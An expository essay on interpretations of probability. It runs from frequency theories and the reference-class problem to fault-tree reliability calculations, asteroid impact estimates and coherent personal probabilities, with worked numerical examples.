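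Langlois and Cosgel think the real difficulty is that an entrepreneur must work out what could happen before assigning probabilities. With fire insurance, everybody agrees that the house will either burn down or not, but a business venture may have outcomes that nobody has thought of. Knight did say that calculable risk requires knowing all the alternatives. In his factory example, however, the problem he described was a lack of similar cases. A manufacturer could list every possible outcome of the expansion and still have no comparable expansions to count.

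### Equal cases and causal models

Like a model-based estimate, an a priori probability needs no record of how often the event has happened, but it has a much narrower basis. The probability of 1/6 for each face of a die comes from the die's symmetry and the assumption that nothing in the throw favours one face. The calculation does not model how the die tumbles and comes to rest. It no longer applies if someone adds a weight to one side, because the die is no longer symmetrical. A physical theory of tumbling might still give probabilities for the weighted die, given some assumption about how people throw it.

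Bernoulli's words "from the cause" suggest something wider than symmetry, and he did consider causes when he tried to count the diseases that could kill each member of a family. But he still needed a list of cases and a measure of how easily each could occur, and he had neither for diseases. His example of successful calculation from causes was the eclipse, which astronomers could predict directly, so they did not need a probability.

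Knight thought that a priori probabilities almost never occur in business. He accepted that business hazards allow "a certain small degree of theoretical treatment", but his example was an insurer judging that a particular building was a better or worse risk than others in its class. He had no separate type for a probability calculated from the way a system works, so the designer's figure of 0.002 for the cooling pump is hard to place in his scheme. It comes neither from a table of pump failures nor from a count of equally probable cases, and it is not an estimate in his sense, because the number follows by arithmetic once the designer has settled the assumptions.

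## Probability as frequency and the refusal of single cases

In Knight's account, an insurer can know what share of a class of buildings will burn without knowing which ones. The frequency view builds this limit into its definition of probability as the share of cases in a long series that have some feature. On this view, a statement about the probability that one particular building will burn is either about a series of buildings or meaningless.

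### Venn's series and von Mises's collectives

The English logician John Venn set out the view at length in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He started from a kind of series that "combines individual irregularity with aggregate regularity". One of his examples is the statement that one cow in ten fails to suckle its young. This means that the proportion tends towards one in ten as we examine more cows, not that exactly two cows in every herd of twenty will fail. He found the same pattern in coin tosses, shipwrecks, marriages and suicides.

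Other writers, such as the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, took probability to measure how strongly we believe something. Venn objected that emotions disturb our beliefs and that, even where we can measure a belief, its strength is often not what the theory prescribes. He also saw a difficulty for his own account, since the regularity it relies on usually breaks down on a very large scale. Leibniz's point about new diseases is an example of such a breakdown. To calculate, we therefore often have to replace the real series with one whose proportions stay fixed.

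According to a reference article from EBSCO, John Maynard Keynes found no careful statement of the frequency theory when he wanted to criticise it in 1921. The mathematician Richard von Mises had begun to develop one in technical papers of 1919, and he set it out in a book, *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, in 1928. He based it on the collective (*Kollektiv*), an infinite sequence of results that meets two conditions.

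The first condition is that relative frequencies settle down. If a result A occurs n(A) times in the first n trials, the fraction n(A)/n must approach a fixed limit as n grows, and that limit is the probability of A in the collective:

P(A) = lim n(A)/n as n → ∞.

The second condition is irregularity. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has a limiting frequency of 1/2 for ones, but nobody would call it random. If it recorded coin tosses, a gambler who bet on 1 after every 0 would never lose. To exclude such sequences, von Mises used place selections in his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*. A place selection is a rule for keeping some members of a sequence and dropping the others. The rule may depend on a member's position and on earlier results, but not on its own result or any later one. In a collective, a place selection must leave the limiting frequency unchanged.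 The condition is also needed for ordinary calculations. If the probability of a one is p, the probability of two ones in a row should be p², which is 1/4 here, but in the alternating sequence two ones never occur in a row.

Critics doubted that any sequence could meet both conditions. If every conceivable rule counts, one of them will list exactly the positions of the ones. Von Mises answered by citing Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland, who had proved that for any countable set of place selections there are sequences that none of them affects. A set of rules is countable if the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as can all the rules that anyone could write down. According to Siegmund-Schultze's *Richard von Mises*, von Mises's work on randomness was rehabilitated in the 1960s.

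### Why one man's death has no probability

Von Mises's best-known example is the death of Mr X, a man of forty. Yap explains, in a paper on teaching probability, that for von Mises the probability of death is a property of the group of insured men that includes Mr X, not of any individual man in it. Von Mises called talk of the probability that Mr X himself will die in the next year "utter nonsense", a phrase that *The Limits of Numerical Probability*, an essay on Knight and the von Mises brothers, quotes with approval.

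He argues that a single event has no probability of its own, because probability is a property of a series and the event belongs to many series with different frequencies.

To illustrate the second premise with invented figures, suppose that a register lists 100,000 men aged forty, of whom 200 die within a year, a rate of 0.002. Mr X, who is on the register, smokes, and 80 of the 20,000 smokers on it die, a rate of 0.004. He has also passed an insurer's medical examination, and 30 of the 30,000 men who passed it die, a rate of 0.001. Mr X belongs to all three classes, and each rate is correct for its class.

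The first premise, that only series have probabilities, is enough to conclude that Mr X's death has none, even if he belongs to just one series. The second premise, that he belongs to several classes, blocks the compromise of assigning him the rate of his class, because he would then have several rates. Without the first premise, the second shows only that his probability is relative to a class, and many things are relative but still real.

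Von Mises was milder in the 1940 address than "utter nonsense" suggests. He said that an event never has a probability "by itself" but can have one as an element of a well-defined sequence, and may have different ones in different sequences. He would presumably have accepted a probability of 0.004 for Mr X as a smoker and 0.001 as a man who had passed the examination. But he refused to apply the theory at all to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, which he said was an isolated fact that belonged to no sequence of repeated observations.

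### Whether only series have probabilities

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who also held a frequency view, argued for the first premise in *Probability and Induction* (1938). Suppose someone gives a die a 5/6 probability of showing more than 1 and watches a single throw. A 1 would not refute the figure, because 5/6 allows for it, and a 4 would not confirm it, because a 4 could also have come up if the probability had been 3/4 or even 1/6. Saying only that one event is more probable than another doesn't help, because the less probable event may still happen. Reichenbach concluded that a probability for one throw has no meaning, because no result of that throw could check it.

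Refusing to assign probabilities to single cases depends on a strict theory of meaning, in which a statement that nobody could verify is meaningless. The frequency view has trouble meeting that standard too. A sequence can begin with a million deaths in a row and still have a limiting frequency of 0.002, so no finite record can verify a limit. Von Mises compared infinite collectives to the infinite straight lines of geometry, which are useful although every real line is finite. Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, instead proposed a "practical limit", where the frequency settles down within a number of trials that people could observe. This makes probabilities checkable, but it is somewhat vague about how many trials are enough.

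Karl Popper made a different argument against the premise in papers of 1957 and 1959. He considered a long sequence of throws with a loaded die that shows six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of six in the sequence is 1/4, yet everyone would say that the probability of a six on the throws with the fair die is 1/6. A frequentist can answer that those throws belong to a different sequence, made up of throws with a fair die. Popper accepted this answer but argued that if the way of producing the results decides which sequence a throw belongs to, the probability is really a property of the conditions that produce the results. He called this property a propensity. It is a tendency of an arrangement, such as a die and a way of throwing it, and it exists even if the arrangement is used only once.

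I think Popper's example shows that frequentists rely on more than frequencies when they choose their sequences, but it is less clear that the example gives Mr X a probability. Someone still has to say which conditions produce his death or survival. A propensity based only on his age and smoking will presumably differ from one that also takes account of his heart and his weekend plans. If every condition is included, the conditions will never recur, so nobody can measure the propensity by repeating them.

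Propensities also fit badly with Bayes' theorem, a problem named after the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A bad relay may give the emergency pump a propensity to fail. The theorem also gives a probability of about 0.69 that the relay is bad, given that the pump has failed. But the relay left the factory years ago, and the pump's failure has no tendency to make it bad. *The propensity theory* (2007) proposes to solve both this problem and that of choosing the conditions by restating the theory with Judea Pearl's mathematics of causes.

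### Looking for the right series

Von Mises said in his book that the obvious response to the second premise, narrowing the class until it fits Mr X exactly, is a process with no end. There is always another characteristic to add, and a class that fits only Mr X contains no one else to count. Venn had also noticed that things belong to many classes, and illustrated this with life insurance, but he saw no theoretical difficulty in it.

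Reichenbach's rule was to stop earlier, at the narrowest class with reliable statistics. In *Probability and Induction* he defends it without relying on intuitions about which cases are alike. Suppose an event happens in half of the cases in a class. Anyone who always predicts it will be right half the time. Now suppose the class divides into two equal parts, and the event happens in a quarter of the cases in one part and three quarters in the other. Someone who knows this can predict that the event will not happen in the first part and will happen in the second, and will be right 75 per cent of the time. So a doctor with a tubercular patient of forty should use the death rate for tubercular people of forty, and use an X-ray to narrow the class further. The doctor can ignore the first letter of the patient's name, because it does not affect the rate.

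This is good advice, but it does not settle Mr X's case. The smokers and the men who passed the examination each include men the other class lacks, so neither class is narrower. The narrowest class on the register is smokers who passed. Suppose there are only 150 of them, none of whom died. The chance of no deaths would be about 0.86 if their true death rate were 0.001 and about 0.55 if it were 0.004, so the record hardly distinguishes the two rates. Whether 150 men make "reliable statistics" is a matter of judgment.

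Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give another example, taken from the philosopher Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 if we go by the whole crowd, 0.1 if we go by the scouts and about 0.33 if we go by the Canadians. These particular numbers show that Alfred paid, although the example is meant to leave the question open. If the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid were all different people, there would be 11 payers, but there were only 10. At least one payer must therefore be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. Information about how classes overlap can sometimes settle a case that the separate frequencies leave open, but Mr X's register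 provides no such information.

Hájek argues that every interpretation of probability faces a reference-class problem, so the second premise also counts against the people who use it. Propensities vary with the specified conditions, and Carnap's probability₁ varies with the evidence, so it has one value given that Mr X smokes and another given that he passed the examination. Degrees of belief avoid the problem if they only have to be consistent, but consistency alone doesn't determine which number to adopt. If we also require a person's belief about Mr X to reflect the death rates, we have to specify which death rates. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that, in medicine, calling a patient's probability a degree of belief doesn't remove the difficulty.

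If Hájek is right, the second premise gives no special reason to prefer the frequency view and doesn't show that single events lack probabilities. Hájek himself concluded that conditional probabilities, such as the probability of death given that a man smokes, are the basic kind.

The problem becomes easier for someone who makes many predictions. Roth and Tolbert consider two statistical models that both match the records for every class anyone has checked, but give many individuals different risks. Suppose that one model gives 10,000 people a 2 per cent risk of death and the other gives the same people 4 per cent. Those 10,000 people form a class, so whoever runs the models can count the deaths among them. About 200 deaths would count against the second model, about 400 against the first and about 300 against both. They can then correct any model that failed and look for the next large group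 to which the models give different risks. Two equally well-supported models therefore can't go on differing much about a large share of the population. They can still differ about Mr X, and the method doesn't help with an event that has no large population around it.

### Acting on a single case

People have to decide about single cases whatever they think probability means. Reichenbach argued that a person can act as if a statement were true without claiming that it is true or even probable. He called a statement treated this way a posit. For example, a person can posit that a die will show a number other than 1, because someone who always posits this will be right five times in six. The 5/6 is the weight of the posit, a rating of how good a bet it is. In his later paper, Reichenbach called the probability of a single event a "fictitious property" that we transfer to it from the class of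 events it belongs to.

Weights also let a person consider what is at stake. If a friend will arrive by train with probability 1/3, it may be worth going to the station, since two wasted trips in three may be a smaller nuisance than leaving the friend waiting once. If the probability is 1/100, it probably isn't. Reichenbach put all of a person's actions, from posting letters to catching trams, into one long series, in which backing the more probable outcome produces more successes overall.

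He was also much more willing than von Mises to find a series for a historical question. He said that we think it probable that Napoleon was ill at the battle of Leipzig because the chronicles that report it are of a type that has usually proved right when checked. The series then consists of reports, so it can be long even though the battle happened only once.

Reichenbach admitted that a man whose friend is dying of tuberculosis wants to know about the friend and not about tuberculosis in general. He replied that believing the doctor is a good policy because it will spare the man disappointments over many such cases. This argument is weaker when one bad outcome ends the series. A patient who dies in an operation with a one in ten chance of death has no later operations to make up for the loss. We can add other patients' operations to the series, but then the policy is good for patients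 as a group.

The same gap between a policy and a case arises with confidence intervals, which Jerzy Neyman developed in the 1930s. A confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a method that captures the true value in a stated proportion of uses. Von Mises illustrated the gap with a device that draws a number x at random between 0 and an unknown upper limit. In nine draws out of ten, x will be more than a tenth of the limit. So a person who says after every draw that the limit lies between x and 10x will be right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the limit is.

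Suppose that x is 0.3. The limit is at least 0.3 and at most 1, so it certainly lies between 0.3 and 3, even though the method is right only 90 per cent of the time. All the errors come from draws in which x is less than 0.1. If x is 0.05, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.5, and such intervals are right only about 77 per cent of the time if all limits up to 1 are equally common.

Neyman held that the 90 per cent applies to the method. Once the data are in, the interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and he denied that there is a 90 per cent probability that it does. Von Mises agreed that the figure describes repeated predictions, and pointed out that counting only the predictions made after the same x uses a different collective. But he insisted that the limit must also vary from one trial to the next, while other statisticians treated it as a constant. After the lecture, Wald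 told him of Neyman's suggestion that the limits could arise in any way, without forming a collective, and von Mises added a footnote accepting this for the 90 per cent figure.

### Three ways to refuse a probability

People who say that nobody can put a probability on a particular war may mean that the war has no probability, that it has one nobody can measure, or that nobody can justify a figure to others. The frequency view implies only the first claim, since it holds that a single event has no probability of its own. The first claim is hard to combine with the second, which assumes that the war has a probability.

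Broad (1937), reviewing von Mises's theory, noted that "probability" in von Mises's sense has a meaning only in reference to collectives, so it is meaningless to ask for the probability of this one throw of a die. This frequentist claim applies however good the records are. Anyone who accepts an insurer's figure for Mr X but rejects a figure for an unprecedented war therefore needs some other reason. They could say, as von Mises did about Napoleon, that the war belongs to no series, but Reichenbach's chronicles show how much that depends on the kind of series one accepts.

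*The Limits of Numerical Probability* uses the frequency view to reject numerical probabilities for human actions while keeping them for accidents such as bursting bottles. It follows the economist Ludwig von Mises, Richard's brother, who held that in such calculations we must know nothing about a case except its class. It argues that we always know more than that about a human action, and can use that knowledge to select cases in a way that changes the frequencies. But a place selection in Richard's sense uses only positions and earlier results, not what we know about each person. If knowing more about individuals ruled out a collective, an insurer's knowledge that Mr X smokes would rule out Richard's own insurance example. Venn had also counted human actions such as marriages and suicides among his regular series.

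In *Probability and Induction*, Reichenbach granted that we cannot determine the probability of a war next year, but only for practical reasons. He thought statistics relating wars to social conditions might one day supply it. Von Mises's claim, by contrast, would still apply to next year's war even if historians had perfect data on thousands of others.

A probability can also be measurable even if no one can defend it. Suppose one person will pay up to 30 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if war breaks out next year, and another will pay only 5 pence. Their bets roughly measure how strongly each expects a war, but neither may be able to give the other a reason to change their mind. Knight's estimates raise the same difficulty, which is also the relevant one for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events.

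## Probabilities derived from causal models

An event that has never happened has no observed frequency, but people may know enough about how it would happen to make a model-based estimate of its probability. The term "model-based" covers at least three kinds of calculation.

One way to derive a probability is to deduce it from symmetry, as with the faces of a fair die. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of Sherlock Holmes, who puts the probability of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel and doesn't know which one contains it. That probability is correct only if each bust is equally likely to contain the jewel.

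The calculated probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth comes from uncertainty about its position and velocity. A physical law gives the path from each starting point, so if astronomers knew the position and velocity exactly, they could predict the path as surely as Bernoulli's eclipses. Because their measurements are imprecise, they calculate what share of the possible orbits ends in a collision.

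Engineers more often break a system into parts, as the designer of the cooling pump did, and combine the parts' probabilities according to how the system fits together. Many models mix these methods. For example, insurers' catastrophe models combine simulated storms with records of damage.

### Fault trees

Engineers developed fault trees to study the accidental launch of a Minuteman nuclear missile, for which they had no useful record of past events. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the method in a September 1962 study of the missile's launch controls. Ericson (1999) credits the idea to Watson and Mearns, who worked there. The next year, Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* gave the missile's contractors common rules for drawing the trees.

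An analyst starts with the event to avoid, called the top event, and writes beneath it whatever could directly cause it. If any one of the causes is enough, an OR gate joins them to the event above. If it takes all of them together, an AND gate does. The analyst then looks for the causes of each cause, and continues down to events whose probabilities somebody can support. For independent events, the arithmetic is:

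AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

When the probabilities are small, the last term hardly matters and analysts usually just add.

The probabilities at the bottom of the tree can come from different sources. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, recommends testing small components many times and counting the failures. Breaking enough wings to do this would be too expensive, so the guide recommends calculating a wing's probability of failure from gusts and other loads. Its example of losing steering control during take-off uses a round 0.01 for the chance that a pilot cannot keep the aircraft straight once the rudder-pedal linkage jams.

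In that example, the tree gives 0.012 failures per 100,000 flight hours, and 0.0043 after engineers redesign the parts that cause the most likely failures. The comparison is probably more trustworthy than either figure, because most of the same assumptions affect both. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA wanted an absolute figure rather than a comparison when it calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back safely. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), the calculated chance was unacceptably low, and this discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

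### Two pumps and a pipe

Suppose that a chemical vessel loses its cooling if pumps A and B both fail, or if pipe C, which they share, breaks. Each time the plant needs the cooling, pump A fails with probability 0.01, pump B with probability 0.001 and the pipe with probability 0.000001. If the failures are independent,

P(no cooling) ≈ 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of pump A's failures flood the room and disable pump B as well. When A has failed, B's probability of failing is no longer 0.001 but 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. The calculation becomes

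P(no cooling) ≈ 0.01 × 0.051 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.00051,

which is some 46 times higher. The plant would lose its cooling about once in 2,000 demands, not once in 91,000.

The pumps' failure probabilities could come from maintenance records. A pipe break, at one in a million demands, is too rare to estimate from this plant's records alone, so someone would have to pool records of many pipes or calculate the stresses. The structure is the arrangement of AND and OR gates, which an engineer can check against the plant's drawings. The independence of the pumps' failures is an assumption, and separate logs for the two pumps would hardly test it. The flooding raises pump B's failures only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, which looks like an ordinary difference between pumps. Someone would have to record when both pumps failed together to notice the connection.

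The assumption also affects what the plant should do. If the failures are independent, replacing B with a pump that never fails on its own would remove ten-elevenths of the risk. If flooding is included, the replacement would remove about 2 per cent, and the money would be better spent on a wall between the pumps.

Boeing warned its contractors about a related mistake. Suppose that each pump fails if its motor fails, with probability 0.01, or if the power supply that both pumps use fails, with probability 0.001. An analyst who works up the tree one gate at a time gets about 0.011 for each pump and 0.011 × 0.011, or 0.00012, for both. But one supply failure stops both pumps, so the right answer is about 0.0011, roughly nine times as high. Boeing's remedy was to simplify the logic before calculating, so that each failure counts only once, but this works only for shared failures that the analyst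 has included in the tree. Boeing also warned against leaving out a shared failure that looks negligible. If the supply failed only once in 10,000 demands, it would be a hundred times less likely to fail than either motor, but omitting it would still halve the result.

Assumptions about repair can matter just as much. For two parts that fail independently at low rates λ₁ and λ₂, with failures that last for times τ₁ and τ₂, Boeing's plan gives the rate at which both are out of action together as

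λ = λ₁ × λ₂ × (τ₁ + τ₂).

The plan assumed a duration of 48 hours for failures that normal maintenance detects and repairs. Under that assumption, two parts that each fail once in 10,000 hours would be out of action at the same time about once in 119 years. If the failures lasted 30 days, this would happen about once in 8 years.

A system's structure can change its calculated failure probability even when the failure records stay the same. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) consider two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 0.001 probability of failing. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and they fail independently, its failure probability is 0.000001. If any failure of either amplifier stops the system, the probability is about 0.002. If only a tenth of the failures can stop the system on their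 own, those failures contribute 0.0002 to its failure probability.

### Event trees and the word "deductive"

An event tree begins with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose the reaction in the vessel overheats once in ten years. The tree branches first on whether the cooling works, then on whether a relief valve opens. If the cooling fails with probability 0.00051, the result from the fault tree, and the valve sticks one time in 100, the vessel overheats with neither protection working 0.1 × 0.00051 × 0.01 times a year, or about once in two million years. This assumes that the flood that disabled the pump did not also jam the valve. Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, as in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

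Engineers call fault trees deductive and event trees inductive. Vesely and colleagues explain that a deductive analysis supposes the system has failed and looks for the causes, while an inductive one supposes a fault and works out its effects. They call the deductive approach "Sherlock Holmesian" because Holmes also starts from the evidence and reconstructs how the crime happened.

Logicians use "deductive" and "inductive" to describe how strongly premises support a conclusion. If the premises of a valid deductive argument are true, its conclusion must be true, whereas a good inductive argument can have true premises and a false conclusion. Much of a detective's reasoning is inductive, because a different culprit might have left the same traces. The arithmetic of both trees is deductive, because anyone who accepts the structure, inputs and assumptions about dependence has to accept the result.

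Narayanan and Kapoor instead call an estimate inductive if it comes from past observations and deductive if it follows from a reliable model of the world. An event tree, which engineers call inductive, would presumably be deductive by this definition, except for any inputs taken from records. Narayanan and Kapoor also use Holmes to illustrate deduction, but they are interested in his precise probability, not his reasoning back from the crime.

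### Asteroid impacts

Narayanan and Kapoor consider asteroids an exception among existential risks because inductive and deductive methods together give a usable probability. They say people can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts, which nobody has seen, from the thousands of small ones observed. People can also use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin the world's agriculture.

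The extrapolation typically uses a power law,

R(>D) = R₀ × (D/D₀)^(−b),

where R(>D) is the yearly number of impacts by asteroids wider than D, and R₀ is the known rate for those wider than D₀. The larger b is, the more quickly impacts become rare as size increases. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, compare several fits to records of fireballs in the Earth's atmosphere. One, from satellite data, gives an asteroid wider than 10 metres about every 14 years, with b = 2.7. Another, from sound waves too low to hear, gives one every two years, with b = 1.8. Extending the first curve to 1 kilometre gives an impact every 3.4 million years, and extending the second gives one every 8,000 years. The two curves differ about sevenfold at 10 metres and more than four-hundredfold at 1 kilometre.

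Astronomers don't have to extrapolate that far, because telescopes can find large asteroids before they hit Earth. *Solar System Objects Observed in the SDSS Commissioning Data* reports about 100 asteroids wider than 1 kilometre for every one wider than 10 kilometres. The paper combines this ratio with a rate of one 10-kilometre impact per 100 million years, based on the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, to get about one 1-kilometre impact per million years. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) instead combines a population model, corrected for the asteroids that surveys miss, with calculated chances of collision, and estimates one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years. These estimates agree to within a factor of two, and they rest much more on asteroid counts and calculated orbits than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests.

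*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often the Earth is hit by asteroids wider than about 140 metres, which can devastate a region. The researchers simulated the paths of 5 million asteroids over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, so each asteroid's yearly probability of impact is 3 / (5,000,000 × 150), or 4 in a billion. Surveys had found 10,502 real asteroids of this size by mid-2023, about 46 per cent of the total according to the average of three published estimates. The total is therefore about 22,800, and multiplying it by the yearly probability for each asteroid gives 0.000091 impacts a year, or about one every 11,000 years.

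Two other recent studies that Nugent and colleagues compare give about 0.00004 impacts a year, and all the estimates they list since 1941 range from 0.00001 to 0.0005, though the oldest gives no size. To show their uncertainty, they recalculated the rate with one more hit and one fewer, which gives 0.00006 to 0.00012. This range is too narrow, because a standard 95 per cent interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, or 0.00002 to 0.00027 a year. They also mention that no known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. Accounting for this would cut the probability for the near future by about half, without changing the long-run rate.

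Models and impact records can be compared directly only for small asteroids, and the two disagree. *NEOMOD 3* estimates one impact by an asteroid wider than 10 metres every 40 years, while the fireball record shows about one every 10 years. Cheng and Scolnic found that the observed rates were 2.2 to 21 times the rate in their model, and they suspect comets account for part of the gap. The disagreement may not extend to kilometre-sized asteroids, which are much easier to find, but it is a reason to be cautious about the models' stated precision.

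The damage threshold has weaker support than the impact rate. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) gives 1 kilometre as the size above which an asteroid is thought capable of causing a global catastrophe. At a density of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre and a speed of 20 kilometres a second, an asteroid of that size has energy equal to about 37,500 megatons of TNT. That is 2,500 times the yield of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test of 1954, so applying nuclear test data to such an asteroid is also an extrapolation. A bomb is not a close substitute for an asteroid. *An Early Warning System for Asteroid Impact* (2010) cites simulations in which an asteroid exploding in the air behaved differently from a stationary explosion at the same height.

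Researchers also use evidence from volcanic eruptions and past impacts, but Nugent and colleagues say models of global effects remain hard to validate. If the survey's ratio of 100 to 1 reflects a steady power law, its exponent b is 2, and raising the threshold from 1 kilometre to 2 would divide the frequency of catastrophes by four.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Vesely and colleagues warned that naive calculations often produce absurd failure probabilities such as 10⁻¹⁶. Such a system will fail much more often, in a way the analyst did not consider. In one of their examples, hardware failure makes a system unavailable with probability 0.000001 in a month. But the operators also shut it down for five minutes a month to check it, which makes it unavailable about 0.0001 of the time. An analyst who considered only the hardware would underestimate the system's unavailability by a factor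 of more than a hundred.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the general problem as a formula. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), but its readers need

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report gives the probability of catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The probability that the argument is flawed and catastrophe occurs is then one in a million. This makes the reader's total probability of catastrophe just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

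This correction matters mainly when the report's figure is very low. It would leave a figure of 10 per cent almost unchanged. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can be that sure that the argument behind such a figure has no mistakes, so nearly all of a reader's remaining doubt has to be about the argument.

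Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations to estimate the chance that it is flawed. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the physics of the time did not include radioactive heating. The designers of Castle Bravo had an adequate theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric units. Ord and colleagues also cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Biomedical papers may be a poor reference class for safety reports in physics, as Ord and colleagues partly acknowledge, but an error rate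 far below 1 in 1,000 would need some explanation.

The other number, P(X | not A), is harder to support. If the reader in the example had thought that a flawed argument left only a one in a million chance of catastrophe, P(X) would have been about two in a billion. A flaw in an argument for safety does not by itself make the danger likely. For example, one influential analysis put the risk from strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet, at less than 2 in a billion for each year that an American collider ran. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found that the analysis had overlooked how weak the Earth's survival is as evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

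The formula also applies to the pumps. Suppose the engineers who calculated 0.000011 think there is a 10 per cent chance that they have overlooked a connection like the flooding. Their overall probability should be 0.9 × 0.000011 + 0.1 × 0.00051, or about 0.00006. The 10 per cent is a judgment estimate, and it now affects the result more than the records of either pump. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, and Ord and colleagues also say that this estimate would require a further argument from outside the model.

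A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. In the paper's main example, a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would decay quickly, that stable ones would probably stay electrically charged, and that stable, neutral ones either would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Like pumps under an AND gate, such arguments must all fail before the conclusion loses its support. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, independently of each other, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If 5 per cent of the flaws in the first would also spoil the second, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, the chance that both are flawed rises to about 1 in 20,000.

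## Personal probability and its limits in small worlds

The plant manager's 0.1 chance that the pump has a bad relay is a judgment estimate, and so is an engineer's 10 per cent chance that a fault tree omits something. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, three writers worked out rules that such numbers should obey. They treated a probability as one person's degree of belief and required it to be consistent with that person's other degrees of belief. This is personal probability, which many writers call subjective probability.

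The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the idea of personal probability in a 1926 talk, "Truth and Probability", published in 1931 after his death. He rejected Keynes's view that people can perceive logical relations of probability. According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability*, only the mathematician Émile Borel had anticipated Ramsey's definition. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a similar definition in his 1935 Paris lectures, published as *La prévision* (1937). The American statistician Leonard Savage then built a general theory of decisions around personal probability in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972).

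### Bets that lose whatever happens

Someone who believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and to sell such a ticket for the same price.

Suppose this person also gives 0.6 to no rain. They will then pay another 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. The two tickets cost £1.20 together and exactly one of them pays out, so the person loses 20p whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Someone who gave 0.3 to each possibility would sell both tickets for 60p in total, pay out £1 and lose 40p. To avoid a sure loss either way, the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

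Degrees of belief are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book from them. With finitely many events, this happens exactly when they follow the ordinary rules of probability. Conditional probabilities have to fit too. The pump log gave 0.1 for freezing weather and 0.002 for freezing weather and a failure together, so the probability of failure given freezing weather is 0.02. If the manager accepts the first two figures but puts the third at 0.05, the manager should be willing to make these three trades before a test:

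- pay £50 for a ticket that pays £1,000 if the pump fails, with a refund if the weather isn't freezing;
- sell for £2 a ticket that pays £1,000 if the weather is freezing and the pump fails;
- pay £5 for a ticket that pays £50 if the weather is freezing.

If the weather is mild, the manager gets the £50 back, keeps the £2 and loses the £5. If it is freezing and the pump fails, the two £1,000 payments cancel out, and the £50 prize covers the cost of the first ticket. If it is freezing and the pump starts, the manager receives only the £50 prize. The manager loses £3 in all three cases. Since all the trades happen before the test, they show only how the manager's present beliefs must fit together. We need a further argument to show that the manager must adopt the conditional probability once the weather turns cold.

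Coherence still doesn't determine the probabilities, so someone who gives 0.9 to the pump failing and 0.1 to it starting is coherent. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives the example of a roulette player who feels lucky and bets accordingly. If the bets are consistent, the player's probabilities satisfy the theory just as well as those of someone who knows how the wheel behaves.

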